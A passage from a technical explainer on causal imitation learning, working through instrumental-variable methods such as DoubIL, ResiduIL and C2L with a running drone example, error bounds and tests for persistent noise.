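where w is fresh noise with variance 1.75σ², the clone's mean squared error. The variance of s̃_t is 0.75² · 4σ² + 1.75σ² = 4σ², the same as for the real position. The fresh noise is unrelated to the recorded action, so

Cov(s̃_t, a_t) = 0.75 · Cov(s_{t-1}, a_t) = 0.75 · (-1.5σ²) = -1.125σ²

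and the regression returns

-1.125 / 4 = -0.281 = -0.5 × 0.75²

The pilot's slope is -0.5 and the clone's is -0.25, so the second regression removes only an eighth of the cloning error.

The regression fails because the pilot chose the recorded action in response to the real position, not the resimulated one. Suppose a gust carried an on-target drone a metre to the right and the pilot steered left. In the resimulation, the fresh noise might carry the drone a metre to the left instead. The new data set would then show a drone on the left being steered further left. Such rows do not favour either direction overall, but they weaken the estimated relationship between position and action, as random errors in measuring the position would.

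For curved policies, the problem is visible in the average squared error at a given previous state, which has three parts:

(E[a_t | s_{t-1}] - E[π(s̃_t) | s_{t-1}])² + Var(a_t | s_{t-1}) + Var(π(s̃_t) | s_{t-1})

DoubIL should minimize the squared difference. Unlike the variance of the recorded action, the variance of π(s̃_t) depends on the policy. It is smaller for policies that respond less to the state, so ordinary regression favours corrections that are too weak.

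The size of this bias depends on the strength of the instrument. For drones with A = B = 1 and pilots who correct different shares of the deviation at each step, the slopes are:

| Pilot's slope | Correlation of successive positions | Cloning | Plain regression in step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| -1 | 0.5 | -0.5 | -0.25 |
| -0.5 | 0.75 | -0.25 | -0.281 |
| -0.1 | 0.95 | -0.05 | -0.090 |
| -0.02 | 0.99 | -0.01 | -0.0196 |

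Plain regression does worse than cloning if the pilot corrects more than about 59 per cent of the deviation at each step. Regression does well if the drone hardly moves between steps, which is common when a controller acts many times a second. But at that rate a gust lasts for many actions, so the learner needs an instrument from further back in time, which is weaker.

### Two ways to repair it

The general solution is the one from DeepIV. Run the simulator twice from each previous state, with independent noise, to get s̃¹ and s̃², and minimize the average of

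(a_t - π(s̃¹)) (a_t - π(s̃²))

Because the two draws are independent given the previous state, the unwanted variance of π(s̃_t) disappears. For a drone policy with slope k, the average is

2σ² + 2.25kσ² + 2.25k²σ²

which is smallest at k = -0.5, the pilot's slope. This loss also makes it possible to test a policy on held-out recordings. Unlike the ordinary prediction error, it favours the pilot's rule, with a loss of 1.44σ² against 1.58σ² for the clone. As Hartford and colleagues caution about their own held-out test, such a score can rank policies but does not show how far the best one is from the truth.

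Extra draws help only if the program combines them correctly. Treating each draw as another row of an ordinary regression leaves the slope at -0.281, no matter how many draws are used. Averaging the policy's actions over the draws before squaring the error gives a slope of -0.419 with four draws and -0.456 with eight.

Another option is to run the simulator once on the clone's average action, without noise. The resimulated position is then 0.75s_{t-1}, with a variance of 2.25σ², and the slope is -1.125/2.25 = -0.5. This is two-stage least squares, and it works only because the drone is linear. It would fail for a pilot who ignores deviations of up to a metre and corrects half of anything beyond that. If the next position is equally likely to be 0 or 2 metres, this pilot's average action is -0.25. The average position is 1 metre, where the pilot would do nothing, but the learner would fit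 an action of -0.25 there.

In the final conference version of the paper, the pseudocode for DoubIL still has plain regression in step 3. The appendix describes a different loss for the experiments, which multiplies two estimates of the policy's average error, made from independent samples, and lets the gradient flow through only one of them. As Swamy and colleagues note there, this loss has the correct gradient. The bias therefore affects anyone who implements the pseudocode as printed, but probably not the reported results.

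### The error bound

Neither the simulator nor the second stage will be perfect, and Swamy and colleagues prove a bound that covers both sources of error. Let δ limit the simulation error: for every policy under consideration, the mean squared difference between its average action at the simulated next states and at the real ones is at most δ. Let ε be the loss that remains after the second stage. Then

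PRMSE(π₂) ≤ √δ + √ε

The proof splits the average error at each previous state into two gaps, one between the recorded actions and the policy's actions in simulation, and the other between the policy's actions in simulation and in reality. By the triangle inequality, the size of the average error is at most the sum of the sizes of the two gaps.

Suppose that the simulator overstates the effect of every action by 10 per cent. The next position then averages 0.725z instead of 0.75z, and a correct second stage returns -0.375/0.725 = -0.517. The projected error is 0.026σ. If the candidate slopes run from -1 to 0, √δ is 0.05σ, about twice the projected error, so the bound holds.

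The bound is much less useful with plain regression than with DeepIV. In their DoubIL lemma, Swamy and colleagues define ε as the mean squared error of the second stage, which includes the noise in the recorded actions and so cannot approach zero. For the drone, ε is at least 1.68σ², so even with a perfect simulator the bound is at least 1.30σ, well above the 0.75σ projected error of a policy that never corrects. The bound becomes informative when ε is the DeepIV loss, the mean squared gap between the average recorded action and the average simulated one, which the expert's policy can bring to zero. Even then, a small projected error guarantees a good policy only if the instrument is strong enough.

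Swamy and colleagues suggest using an older state as the instrument when the disturbance lasts longer. In DoubIL, running the clone for several steps is not enough to do this. The clone's slope of -0.25 is right for one step from a recorded position, because that position contains information about the wind. A resimulated position contains no such information about the noise in the next action. Starting from z, two steps with the clone give an average position of 0.75² z = 0.5625z, whereas the real drone's average is 0.375z. A learner that used s_{t-2} as the instrument and resimulated s_t this way would get a slope of -0.333, even with the correct loss in the second stage. It could instead learn the distribution of s_t given s_{t-2} directly from the log, but it would then lose the benefit of the simulator.

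## The game-theoretic algorithm ResiduIL and the 2022 evidence

DoubIL needs a simulator to generate two independent states for every recorded one. Swamy and colleagues designed their other algorithm, ResiduIL, for cases where the learner has only logged data. Like DoubIL, ResiduIL aims for a policy with zero projected error, but it uses a game between the policy and a second function that predicts the policy's errors.

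### From the moment restriction to a game

Let m(z) be the policy's average error one step after state z:

m(z) = E[a_t - π(s_t) | s_{t-1} = z]

The expert's policy makes m(z) zero everywhere, but a policy learned from a finite log will not do so exactly. Swamy and colleagues therefore allow some slack δ(z) at each previous state and choose the policy that needs the least:

minimize ½E[δ(z)²] subject to |m(z)| ≤ δ(z)

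The usual method for such problems is a Lagrangian, which replaces each constraint with a charge for violating it. If f(z) is the rate of the charge at z, the Lagrangian is

L = E[f(z)(m(z) - δ(z)) + ½δ(z)²]

The absolute value is gone because f(z) can be positive or negative. The derivative with respect to δ(z) is zero when δ(z) = f(z), and substituting this leaves

L = E[f(z)m(z) - ½f(z)²]

Doubling L does not change the solution. Because f depends only on the previous state, the average error m(z) can also give way to the individual errors. The result is the game that ResiduIL solves:

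min over π, max over f of E[2(a_t - π(s_t)) f(s_{t-1}) - f(s_{t-1})²]

For a given previous state, the payoff is 2mf - f², which equals m² - (f - m)². The best f is therefore m, which makes the overall payoff the average of m(z)², the squared projected error. The function f, called the adversary, has to predict the policy's error from the previous state, while the policy has to leave no error predictable from that state. The name ResiduIL refers to this residual error.

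The game also removes the need for a second sample. DoubIL needs two draws because its gradient multiplies the policy's average error by the average derivative of its action. In the game, f takes the place of the average error, so the policy's gradient is

-2E[f(s_{t-1}) π′(s_t)]

where π′ is the derivative of the policy with respect to its parameters. This is a single average, and each recorded step gives an unbiased estimate of it. The adversary's own training is an ordinary regression of the policy's errors on the previous states. Neither step requires the distribution of possible next states, so ResiduIL needs no simulator. The drawback is that the policy's gradient is only as good as the current f.

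Other imitation methods also use an adversary, but they let the learner practise in a simulator and train the adversary to tell the learner's flights from the demonstrations. Swamy and colleagues explain that this fails here because the simulator has no wind. The pilot's own rule would fly straight in it, so the adversary could easily tell those flights from the swerving demonstrations, and the method would penalise the correct policy.

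### The drone game by hand

Let both players in the running example use straight lines, with π(s) = ks for the policy and f(z) = wz for the adversary. The log supplies three averages: E[s_{t-1}a_t] = -1.5σ², E[s_{t-1}s_t] = 3σ² and E[s_{t-1}²] = 4σ². The payoff is

2w(-1.5 - 3k)σ² - 4w²σ² = -6w(k + 0.5)σ² - 4w²σ²

For a fixed k, the best reply is w = -0.75(k + 0.5). For the clone, k = -0.25, so w = -0.1875. This is the clone's average error one step after the drone was a metre to the right, when the recorded actions average -0.375 and the clone's actions average -0.25 × 0.75 = -0.1875.

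The payoff's derivative with respect to k is -6wσ². When w is negative, lowering k reduces the payoff, so the policy learns to correct more strongly. When the adversary plays its best reply, the payoff is 2.25σ²(k + 0.5)². This is smallest at the pilot's slope of -0.5, where the adversary has nothing left to predict and w is zero.

### The origin of the adversary

*Minimax Estimation of Conditional Moment Models* (Dikkala, Lewis and colleagues, 2020) developed this game for instrumental variable problems in general. The paper's version for neural networks is called AGMM, short for adversarial GMM, a name from a preliminary paper, *Adversarial Generalized Method of Moments* (2018).

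In ordinary GMM, the researcher chooses a finite list of instruments, such as the 24 lagged series in the study of the Federal Reserve. But a conditional moment restriction implies infinitely many moment conditions, because the error times any function of the instrument must average zero. In AGMM, the adversary searches for the function whose condition the current model violates most. The f² term penalizes large functions, so the best f shrinks as the model improves. Dikkala and colleagues show that this penalty allows the projected error to fall quickly as data accumulate, and they argue that convergence can be slower without it.

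In one simulation with 2,000 observations, ten inputs and ten instruments, AGMM had a lower average error than regularized two-stage least squares on seven of nine response curves. It did much worse on a cubic curve, with an error of 0.426 against 0.061, because the least-squares method already used cubic terms. Random forests trained to solve the same game beat AGMM's neural networks on seven of the nine curves, so the game does not require neural networks, and they are not always the best choice for it.

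The choice of adversary also matters. An adversary limited to linear functions of the previous position, with no intercept, would miss a drone policy that adds a multiple of the squared position to every action. With normally distributed shocks, the squared position is uncorrelated with the previous position, so the added term would not change the payoff.

An adversary can also be too flexible for a finite log. If no previous state occurs twice and f can take any value at each one, the best f equals each error, and the payoff becomes the average squared error. Cloning minimizes the same loss, so ResiduIL would return the clone, much as the random quarters of birth gave the ordinary regression estimate. Swamy and colleagues limited the adversary with a small penalty on its size and a general penalty on large network weights.

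### Optimistic gradient steps

Two networks that train against each other may never settle on a solution. Daskalakis, Ilyas and colleagues studied this problem in *Training GANs with Optimism* (2017), for image generators that learn by competing with a second network. Their simplest example is a game where one player picks x to minimize xy and the other picks y to maximize it. The solution is x = y = 0, but they prove that if neither number starts at zero, ordinary gradient steps move away from this solution. With a step size of 0.1, the distance from the solution grows by about 64 per cent over 100 steps.

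ResiduIL uses optimistic steps instead:

π ← π - η(2g_π - g̃_π)

f ← f + η(2g_f - g̃_f)

Here η is the step size, g is the current gradient and g̃ is the previous one. Since 2g - g̃ equals g + (g - g̃), each player moves as if the gradient will change by the same amount again. In the same game with the same step size, the distance from the solution falls by about 39 per cent over 100 steps. *Interaction Matters* (2018) proves that the distance shrinks exponentially in games of this type. Swamy and colleagues took the method from *Fast Convergence of Regularized Learning in Games* (2015).

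The drone game is easier than this example because the term f² damps the oscillation. With σ = 1, ordinary gradient steps also reach the pilot's slope if η is below about 0.22. Neural networks are harder, and the convergence proofs do not cover them. Swamy and colleagues prove that if training gets within ε of a solution, the projected error is at most √ε. This result requires that the candidate policies include the expert's and that the adversary can represent every m(z). It also requires the set of policies and the set of adversary functions to be convex, which sets of neural networks of a fixed size generally are not.

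### From projected error to lost reward

A small projected error does not by itself mean that the policy is close to the expert's. The ill-posedness κ measures how far apart the two can be. It is the largest ratio, over all candidate policies, of the true error to the projected error:

κ = max over π of √E[(π_E(s) - π(s))²] / PRMSE(π)

For a drone policy with slope k, the true error is 2σ|k + 0.5| and the projected error is 1.5σ|k + 0.5|. This ratio is the same for every linear policy, so κ = 1/0.75 = 1.33, the inverse of the correlation between successive positions. If the instrument were the current state, κ would be 1. κ grows as the instrument weakens, for instance when the disturbance lasts longer and the learner must use an older state.

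κ also depends on the set of candidate policies. Adding the oscillating policy from the previous section raises κ from 1.33 to more than 5,000. A neural network can represent such a policy, so keeping κ small requires other restrictions, such as a preference for smooth functions.

Let J(π) be the expected total reward over T steps, with each step's reward between -1 and 1. Swamy and colleagues state that a policy with a projected error of at most ε satisfies

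J(π_E) - J(π) ≤ cκεT²

The argument has three steps. First, by the definition of κ, the true error is at most κε. Second, if two intended actions are a distance d apart, adding the noise gives two distributions of executed actions, and the probability of any event differs between them by at most cd. Swamy and colleagues call this property c-total-variation stability. For normal noise with a standard deviation of 1, c = 1/2 is enough, so intended actions 0.1 apart change no probability by more than 5 percentage points. Third, such a difference can arise at each of the T steps and affect the reward at every remaining step, which gives the factor T².

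The bound is loose. With σ = 1, the clone's true error is 0.5, and the bound on the loss over a 100-step flight is 2,500, although two flights of that length can differ by at most 200. The bound is informative only if κε is below 0.04, which requires the clone's slope to be within 0.02 of the pilot's.

The bound also assumes that the learner flies in the same noise as the expert. The proof relies on noise to blur small differences between actions, and c grows as the noise weakens. In still air, even nearly identical actions remain fully distinct, so no finite c exists and the bound gives no guarantee. If the weather changes, Swamy and colleagues guarantee only that a learner with zero projected error will earn the same reward as the expert would in the new conditions, again provided that the demonstrations cover the states the learner reaches.

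### The shock that carries over

The last step of the proof has a gap. It compares the expert and the learner using a function Q(s, a), the future reward after executing action a in state s. This works only if s and a contain everything relevant to the future, which they do not in this model because the newest shock in a_t is also part of a_{t+1}.

For example, suppose a drone is a metre to the right, where the pilot intends -0.5 and the clone intends -0.25. If the executed action is 0 in both cases, the noise must have been 0.5 for the pilot and 0.25 for the clone. Because the noise persists, the pilot's next action is likely to contain a larger push to the right than the clone's. The same state and action lead to different futures, so one function Q cannot describe both.

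Adding the carried shock to the state would make the state a full summary again, but the noise would then no longer obscure the intended action. Anyone who knew the executed action and both shocks could recover the intended action exactly by subtracting the shocks.

An example that is not in the paper shows that the bound itself can fail. Suppose the expert always intends 0, while the learner alternates between intending δ and -δ. If we reverse the sign of every second executed action and keep a running total, the shocks cancel because each one enters two successive actions, so the total never contains more than two shocks. The learner's deviations, however, shift the total by δ per step.

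Now let T = 1,000 and δ = 0.0001, with standard normal shocks. The environment fits a line to the running total over the first 500 steps. In each of the last 500 steps, the reward is 1 if the line's slope is below δ/2 and -1 otherwise. The expert's total reward averages 64 and the learner's averages -64, a difference of 128. If the state includes the step number, κ is 1, so the bound on this difference is only 50.

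Comparing the probabilities of whole flights, instead of single actions, gives a weaker but valid bound of about 0.7κεT^2.5/σ for normal shocks with standard deviation σ. The possible loss still grows with the length of the flight and the weakness of the instrument. Real machines are unlikely to behave like this contrived example, but the factor T² in the published bound cannot be relied on for long flights.

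### The 2022 experiments

Swamy and colleagues tested both algorithms against cloning on three simulated control tasks: landing a spacecraft (LunarLander), running with a two-legged robot (HalfCheetah) and walking with a four-legged one (Ant). They trained the expert policies by reinforcement learning. They added a fresh normal shock and the previous step's shock to each expert action. The standard deviation of the noise was 0.5 for LunarLander, 3 for HalfCheetah and 2 for Ant.

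They also simplified LunarLander by fixing the shape of the ground, switching off the simulator's own random noise and removing the lander's legs. They removed the legs because the recorded state did not include the state of the leg joints, which would have been another hidden variable.

Each method learned from 10 to 50 demonstrations, and the results combine four runs. On all three tasks, the researchers measured the mean squared difference between the learner's action and the expert's intended action, using states from noisy expert trajectories and from trajectories without noise. For the two robots, they also ran the learned policies with and without noise and recorded the total reward.

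Both algorithms came closer than cloning to the intended actions on all three tasks. On HalfCheetah and Ant they also earned more reward, and with enough demonstrations they nearly matched the expert. It is hard to say how large the differences from cloning were, because the paper presents these results only as curves with standard errors, and the page for the released code, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues' *CausIL*, has no table of results either.

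These experiments show that the algorithms can work with neural networks when the model is right, but they do not test whether it is right for real machines, because Swamy and colleagues generated the noise to fit it. The noise was additive, lasted for exactly two actions and was invisible to the expert, so the previous state was a valid instrument by construction. Swamy writes in a blog post that "the arrow of time gives us an instrument for free", which is true here because the researchers knew when each shock ended. Someone with a real flight log usually does not know this. The tasks also contained only one kind of confounder, whereas Shao and colleagues argue that several can occur together in practice.

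DoubIL had extra help because its first stage had to learn only the average action in each state, and the researchers then added normally distributed noise of a suitable size. With real noise of unknown shape, the learner would have to estimate the whole distribution of actions in each state.

On LunarLander, Swamy and colleagues report that their algorithms' advantage over cloning was clearest with few demonstrations. If the advantage came from correcting confounding, it should be clearer with more data, which reduces the random error of every method but leaves the bias of cloning in place. In the interest-rate simulations, ordinary regression did best in small samples for this reason. Part of the advantage on LunarLander may therefore come from something else, such as less overfitting. ResiduIL trained for as many steps as cloning but at one-sixth the learning rate, which could have that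 effect. A comparison on the same tasks without carried-over noise would have separated the two explanations.

On LunarLander, but not on the two robot tasks, ResiduIL's loss also included a cloning term with a weight of 0.05. In the drone example, adding this term to the squared projected error would make training more stable but bias the learned slope slightly, from -0.5 to about -0.48.

An earlier workshop version, *What Would the Expert do(·)?* (Swamy, 2021), included experiments only on a simulated rocket landing, but it also discussed types of confounding for which cloning performs better than an instrumental method. The 2022 experiments include no such case, so they do not show when the instrumental method stops outperforming cloning.

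### Testing a log for persistent noise

Someone with a real log first has to find out whether it contains persistent noise at all. Swamy and colleagues propose comparing the cloned policy with the instrumental one. If cloning has found E[a | s] exactly and the instrumental method has found E[a | do(s)] exactly, then

π_BC(s) - π_IV(s) = E[u | s]

where π_BC is the cloned policy, π_IV is the instrumental one and u is the carried-over shock, u_{t-1}. In the running example the difference is -0.25s - (-0.5s) = 0.25s, so a drone that is a metre to the right is on average still receiving a push of 0.25 to the right. The comparison also shows where the noise matters most. On LunarLander, the difference was largest near the centre of the horizontal range.

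Economists have used the same comparison for decades, under the name of the Durbin–Wu–Hausman test. For a single slope b, the test statistic is

(b_IV - b_OLS)² / (Var(b_IV) - Var(b_OLS))

where OLS is ordinary regression. If there is no confounding, both methods estimate the same slope, and the statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom in large samples. A value above 3.84 is then significant at the 5 per cent level.

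*Increasing the Power of Specification Tests* describes an equivalent version that Jerry Hausman proposed in 1978. This version adds the first-stage residual, the part of the state that the instrument does not predict, to the regression of actions on states and tests whether the residual's coefficient is zero. In the drone log the residual is v_t = s_t - 0.75s_{t-1}, with variance 1.75σ². Its covariance with the disturbance is σ², so its coefficient is 1/1.75 = 0.57, and the coefficient on the position becomes -0.5, the pilot's slope.

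The economists' test has a significance level, but Swamy and colleagues do not provide one. They say only that a large difference in a big enough data set probably indicates persistent noise. With neural networks, a difference could also come from the training, since the two methods use different losses and may use different settings. Retraining from other random starting points would show how much of the difference is stable.

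A small difference can mislead when the instrument is weak. Doko Tchatoka and Dufour (2017), in *Exogeneity tests, incomplete models, weak identification and non-Gaussian distributions*, prove that such tests have little power in that case. If the instrument contains no information about the input, the test detects confounding no more often than it raises false alarms. Hausman had already warned, in *Specification tests in econometrics*, that power matters whenever the test finds nothing. A log that passes the test may be free of persistent noise, or its old states may predict the new ones too weakly for the test to detect that noise.

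An invalid instrument is worse, because collecting more data does not help. The manual for Stata's *hausman* command describes the test as comparing an efficient estimator with one that is "known to be consistent". When the wind fades slowly, no past state gives a consistent estimator. With ρ = 0.8, the slope from cloning and the slope from using the previous state as an instrument differ by only 0.06, a seventh of the true cloning error. With a long log, the test would still detect a problem, but anyone who took the difference as the effect of the wind would badly underestimate that effect. If the pilot corrects the whole deviation at every step, the two slopes are identical and the test detects nothing, however strong the wind is.

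The test can also raise a false alarm. Suppose that the noise is independent from step to step, and that the pilot uses the last two positions:

a_t = -0.5s_t + 0.2s_{t-1} + u_t

Cloning from the current position alone gives a slope of -0.375, and the instrumental estimate is -0.18. They differ because exclusion is violated, although such a large difference would suggest persistent noise. The instrumental estimate is further than that first slope from the true weight of -0.5 on the current position. Cloning from both positions would recover the pilot's rule.

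## Longer disturbances and the choice of past state, 2022 to 2026

The 2022 algorithms use the previous state as the instrument, which is valid only if each shock affects no more than two successive actions. If shocks last longer, the instrument must be an older state. Choosing that state requires knowing how long the shocks last, and an older state will predict the present one less well.

Suppose that each shock lasts for three actions, so that e_t = u_t + u_{t-1} + u_{t-2}. The noise span q, the largest number of steps over which two disturbances are still correlated, is now 2 instead of 1. The drone's previous position, s_{t-1}, contains the shock u_{t-2}, which is also in e_t. The position before that contains only older shocks. With unlimited data, the ratio estimator gives these slopes for the pilot whose true slope is -0.5:

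| Instrument | Learned slope |
|---|---|
| None (cloning) | -0.159 |
| s_{t-1} | -0.338 |
| s_{t-2} | -0.5 |
| s_{t-3} | -0.5 |

In general, if the disturbance reaches the state only through the actions, s_{t-q} is the most recent valid instrument, and all older states are valid too.

### The cost of going further back

The ill-posedness κ is the largest ratio of a policy's true error to its projected error, and it measures what the learner loses by using an older state. For straight-line drone policies, κ is the inverse of the correlation between the instrument and the current position. In the running example, where shocks last for two actions, κ is 1.33 for the position one step back, 2.67 for two steps back and 5.33 for three steps back. The random error of the estimate grows in proportion to κ, so the learner needs 16 times as much data with the position three steps back as with the position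 one step back to reach the same random error.

Shao and colleagues prove that κ never decreases as the instrument gets older. Their instrument is the whole history up to some past step, so an older instrument contains only part of the information in a newer one. Conditioning on less information averages out more of the policy's error, which makes less of it detectable, while the true error stays the same.

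This comparison is between different instruments in the same log. Longer gusts also change the log, because they push the drone the same way for longer, which makes its successive positions more alike. If the learner always uses the most recent valid state, κ therefore rises more slowly, from 1.33 for q = 1 to 1.80 for q = 2 and 2.35 for q = 3.

Swamy and colleagues studied the effect of longer noise in a simulation of a brick sliding on a frozen lake. The state is the brick's position and velocity, and the expert is the best linear controller for a quadratic cost. They added the current shock and the H previous ones to every action, and simulated 1,000 runs of 200 steps. They then computed an upper bound on κ for linear policies:

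κ ≤ √( λ_max(E[s_t s_tᵀ]) / λ_min(E[ŝ_t ŝ_tᵀ]) ), with ŝ_t = E[s_t | s_{t-H}]

Here λ_max and λ_min are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of a matrix. The bound is large if the old state predicts almost nothing about some combination of position and velocity. It rose with H, as expected.

How fast it rose is less reliable. The predictable part of the state was too small to estimate well from noisy runs, so Swamy and colleagues calculated it as (A + BK)^H s_{t-H}. This formula would be right if the noise after step t-H were unrelated to the state at that step. But a drone that is off to the right has usually just met a gust from the left, and that gust is still blowing. For the running example the formula gives a coefficient of 0.5, while the true one is 0.75. The gap widens as the noise lasts longer:

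| H | κ for the drone, using the formula | True κ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.80 |
| 3 | 8 | 2.35 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 7.3 |

Longer noise does weaken the instrument, but for the drone the formula greatly exaggerates how much.

### Three ways of counting

An instrument that is one step too recent is invalid, and the papers count the length of a disturbance differently:

| Work | Symbol | Meaning | In terms of q | Value in the 2022 model | Instrument |
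|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swamy and colleagues | H | Age of the oldest shock in an action | q | 1 | s_{t-H} |
| Zeng and colleagues | τ | The same, according to their equations | q | 1 | s_{t-τ} |
| Shao and colleagues | k | Separation at which disturbances become independent | q + 1 | 2 | History up to s_{t-k} |

Zeng and colleagues also write that their model reduces to the 2022 model when τ is 2. This fits their equations only if τ counts the affected actions. The instrument s_{t-τ} is valid on either reading of τ, but if τ counts the affected actions, the instrument is one step older than necessary.

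Shao and colleagues go back one step further than the other two because, in their simulations, the disturbance also affects the state directly at the same time step. In their ticket-pricing task, for instance, an airline's operating costs reduce its profit (the state) and raise its price (the action). The state s_{t-q} therefore contains a disturbance that is still correlated with the current one, so the most recent valid instrument is s_{t-q-1}. Even noise that is independent from step to step biases a clone here, because it enters the state and the action together.

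Sometimes how long a disturbance lasts follows from how information becomes available. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) points out that operating costs eventually become known, and that the noise still hidden at that point is independent of the noise hidden earlier. Most disturbances have no published date at which they become known. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) lists time-limited confounding among the assumptions that instrumental methods typically make so that they don't need a causal diagram.

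### Searching the log for a valid state

Zeng and colleagues try to find the right past state from the data. They first showed that the 2022 algorithms perform much worse when each shock lasts for three actions instead of two. Their method, C2L (Confounded Causal Imitation Learning), then tests past states one at a time:

1. Take a candidate state s_k and find a policy l whose error averages zero at every value of s_k.
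2. Compute the residual R = a_t - l(s_t).
3. Test whether R is independent of s_k.
4. If the test rejects independence, discard the candidate and try another, up to a chosen number of steps back. Otherwise, use this candidate as the instrument.

If the candidate is valid, l is the expert's policy and R is the disturbance, which is independent of s_k. If the candidate is invalid, R also contains the difference π_E(s_t) - l(s_t), which may depend on s_k. Step 1 has already made the average of R zero at every value of s_k, so the test can only detect dependence in the spread or shape of R. It uses the Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), which checks whether samples with similar values of s_k also tend to have similar values of R.

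Any such test needs assumptions about how the variables affect one another. Gunsilius (2018), in *Testability of instrument validity under continuous endogenous variables*, proved Judea Pearl's 1995 conjecture that if the input is continuous and the model is otherwise unrestricted, even unlimited data cannot show that an instrument is invalid. He also showed that fairly weak restrictions, such as continuity, make a test possible in theory. C2L restricts the model by assuming that the noise is added to the expert's action.

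Three theorems support C2L. The first shows that a valid past state always passes. The second shows that in linear systems an invalid state always fails if some of the noise is not normally distributed. The third shows that in nonlinear systems an invalid state always fails if, for every wrong policy l, the mixed derivative ∂² log p / ∂R ∂s_k is not zero, where p is the joint density of the residual R and the candidate s_k.

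The third theorem depends mainly on that condition. For smooth, positive densities, two variables are independent exactly when this derivative is zero everywhere. The theorem therefore assumes that a wrong policy leaves a detectable dependence, but it does not specify which machines and experts meet this assumption.

Guo, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Testability of Instrumental Variables in Additive Nonlinear, Non-Constant Effects Models*, developed the same criterion for instruments in general. Their version of the first theorem also requires completeness. Without it, step 1 has more than one solution, and a valid candidate can yield the wrong policy. They also show that in a linear system with an independent outside instrument, the criterion cannot detect a violation of exclusion. If Z moves X by τ per unit and also moves Y directly by ν per unit, the data look exactly like those from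 a valid instrument with a slope larger by ν/τ. C2L rules this case out by assuming that the expert reacts only to the current state.

The criterion can also reject a useful instrument. For example, if gusts are stronger near a building but still average zero there, the spread of the residual depends on the past position. The moment restriction would still recover the pilot's policy, but the criterion would reject the past state.

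### Why every candidate passes in a linear Gaussian system

Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that if the system is linear and all the noise is normally distributed, every past state passes the test. The proof, which Guo and colleagues spell out, is short. For any candidate s_k, let l be the straight line with the slope from the ratio estimator:

b = Cov(a_t, s_k) / Cov(s_t, s_k)

The covariance of the residual with the candidate is then

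Cov(a_t - b s_t, s_k) = Cov(a_t, s_k) - b Cov(s_t, s_k) = 0

In a linear system with normal noise, the residual and the candidate are jointly normal, so zero covariance implies independence, and the candidate passes whether or not it is valid.

In the drone log with three-action shocks, using the previous position as the instrument gives the wrong slope, -0.338, yet the residual is independent of that position. Even the current position passes this independence check as its own instrument, and using it would mean accepting the clone.

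Guo and colleagues illustrate the problem with a hidden variable U that affects the instrument, the input and the outcome:

Z = 2U + noise, X = 1.5Z + 0.8U + noise, Y = X + 3.5U + noise

The true slope of Y on X is 1, but the ratio estimator gives 16.1/9.1 = 1.77. When all the variables were normally distributed, the residual was independent of Z. When U had an exponential distribution, or Z depended on e^U instead of 2U, the residual visibly depended on Z. Skewed noise or a curved relationship can therefore expose an invalid instrument.

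The signal may still be weak. Suppose the shocks in the three-action drone log follow an exponential distribution, which is strongly skewed, and the candidate is the previous position. The residual is then correlated with the square of that position, but only at about -0.03. A test based on this correlation alone would need roughly 7,000 independent observations to detect it reliably, and successive steps of a flight are far from independent.

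### What the reported accuracies mean

Zeng and colleagues tested C2L on the three tasks from 2022: LunarLander, HalfCheetah and Ant. They used 10 to 50 demonstrations, noise durations from 3 to 7, and seven noise distributions, including normal, uniform, exponential and Laplace. By default the noise was normal with a duration of 3. With enough demonstrations, C2L identified valid instruments with over 80 per cent accuracy in all configurations and about 90 per cent on HalfCheetah and Ant.

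The default noise is normal, which is consistent with the theory because these simulators are not linear. In the default runs, however, the test could succeed only because the dynamics or the expert's policy was nonlinear. Non-normal noise, which makes the test work in a linear system, made the results on LunarLander slightly less stable. The accuracies are therefore weak evidence of how the test would perform on a machine that behaves almost linearly, such as a drone hovering near its target. On such a machine with normal noise, a well-calibrated test at the 5 per cent level would accept the previous state 95 per cent of the time, however long the gusts last.

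A failure to reject independence is also only weak evidence of independence, since a short log may have too little data to reveal dependence. If the test wrongly rejects a valid state, the search can move on to an older one, which is also valid but a weaker instrument, whereas wrongly accepting an invalid state ends the search and biases the policy. A user of C2L should therefore prefer a test that rejects easily, such as one at the 20 per cent level. The reported accuracy does not distinguish between the two errors.

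Guo and colleagues also note that tests like HSIC lose power when there are many variables, and that the theory of HSIC assumes independent observations. In a flight log, the residual and the old state both drift slowly, so they can appear related by chance. Guo and colleagues fit the policy on one part of the data and test it on the rest. For a flight log, it would make sense to split by whole flights.

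Once C2L has chosen a state, it learns the policy in one of two ways. The offline version is ResiduIL with s_k in place of s_{t-1}. The other version runs the clone in a simulator from s_k to the present. The resimulated positions therefore contain no information about the wind, a fault that also affects DoubIL over several steps. With three-action shocks and the valid state s_{t-2}, the plain regression in C2L's pseudocode would give the drone a slope of -0.197, hardly better than the clone's -0.159. With the loss that corrects DoubIL, the slope would reach only -0.394.

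Zeng and colleagues nevertheless report that both versions beat cloning, ResiduIL and DoubIL on all three tasks, over five runs each. The advantage was largest with few demonstrations and also appeared in the environments without confounding. An older instrument should perform worst when data are scarce, so part of the gain probably has another source.

### Comparing several past states

C2L examines each past state separately. The overidentification test, associated with Denis Sargan and Lars Hansen, compares several instruments with one another. Valid instruments should all lead to the same policy, so the test fits one policy using all of them and checks whether any still predicts the residual. If all the instruments are valid, the test statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of instruments minus the number of coefficients.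 Hansen's version can allow for correlation between successive disturbances, which is necessary when analyzing a flight log.

This comparison can work where C2L cannot. In the linear, normal drone log with three-action shocks, the previous position, s_{t-1}, gives a slope of -0.338, and s_{t-2} gives -0.5. This difference would be detectable in a long enough log, so a user could tell that at least one of the two states is invalid. The slope stays the same for states earlier than s_{t-2}, the first valid one. If the span is finite, a user can start with a group of past states and repeatedly drop the most recent one until the rest give the same slope.

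But different instruments can give the same wrong estimate. When the wind fades slowly (ρ = 0.8), old states are related to the present one mainly through the wind itself, so the distant states all give an incorrect slope close to -0.2.

An independence test would make matters worse in this case. With the true slope, the residual is the wind itself:

a_t + 0.5 s_t = u_t + 0.8u_{t-1} + 0.64u_{t-2} + ...

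With the wrong slope, it is

a_t + 0.2 s_t = u_t + 0.5u_{t-1} + 0.25u_{t-2} + ...

The second residual forgets the past faster, so it looks more independent of old states than the true disturbance does.

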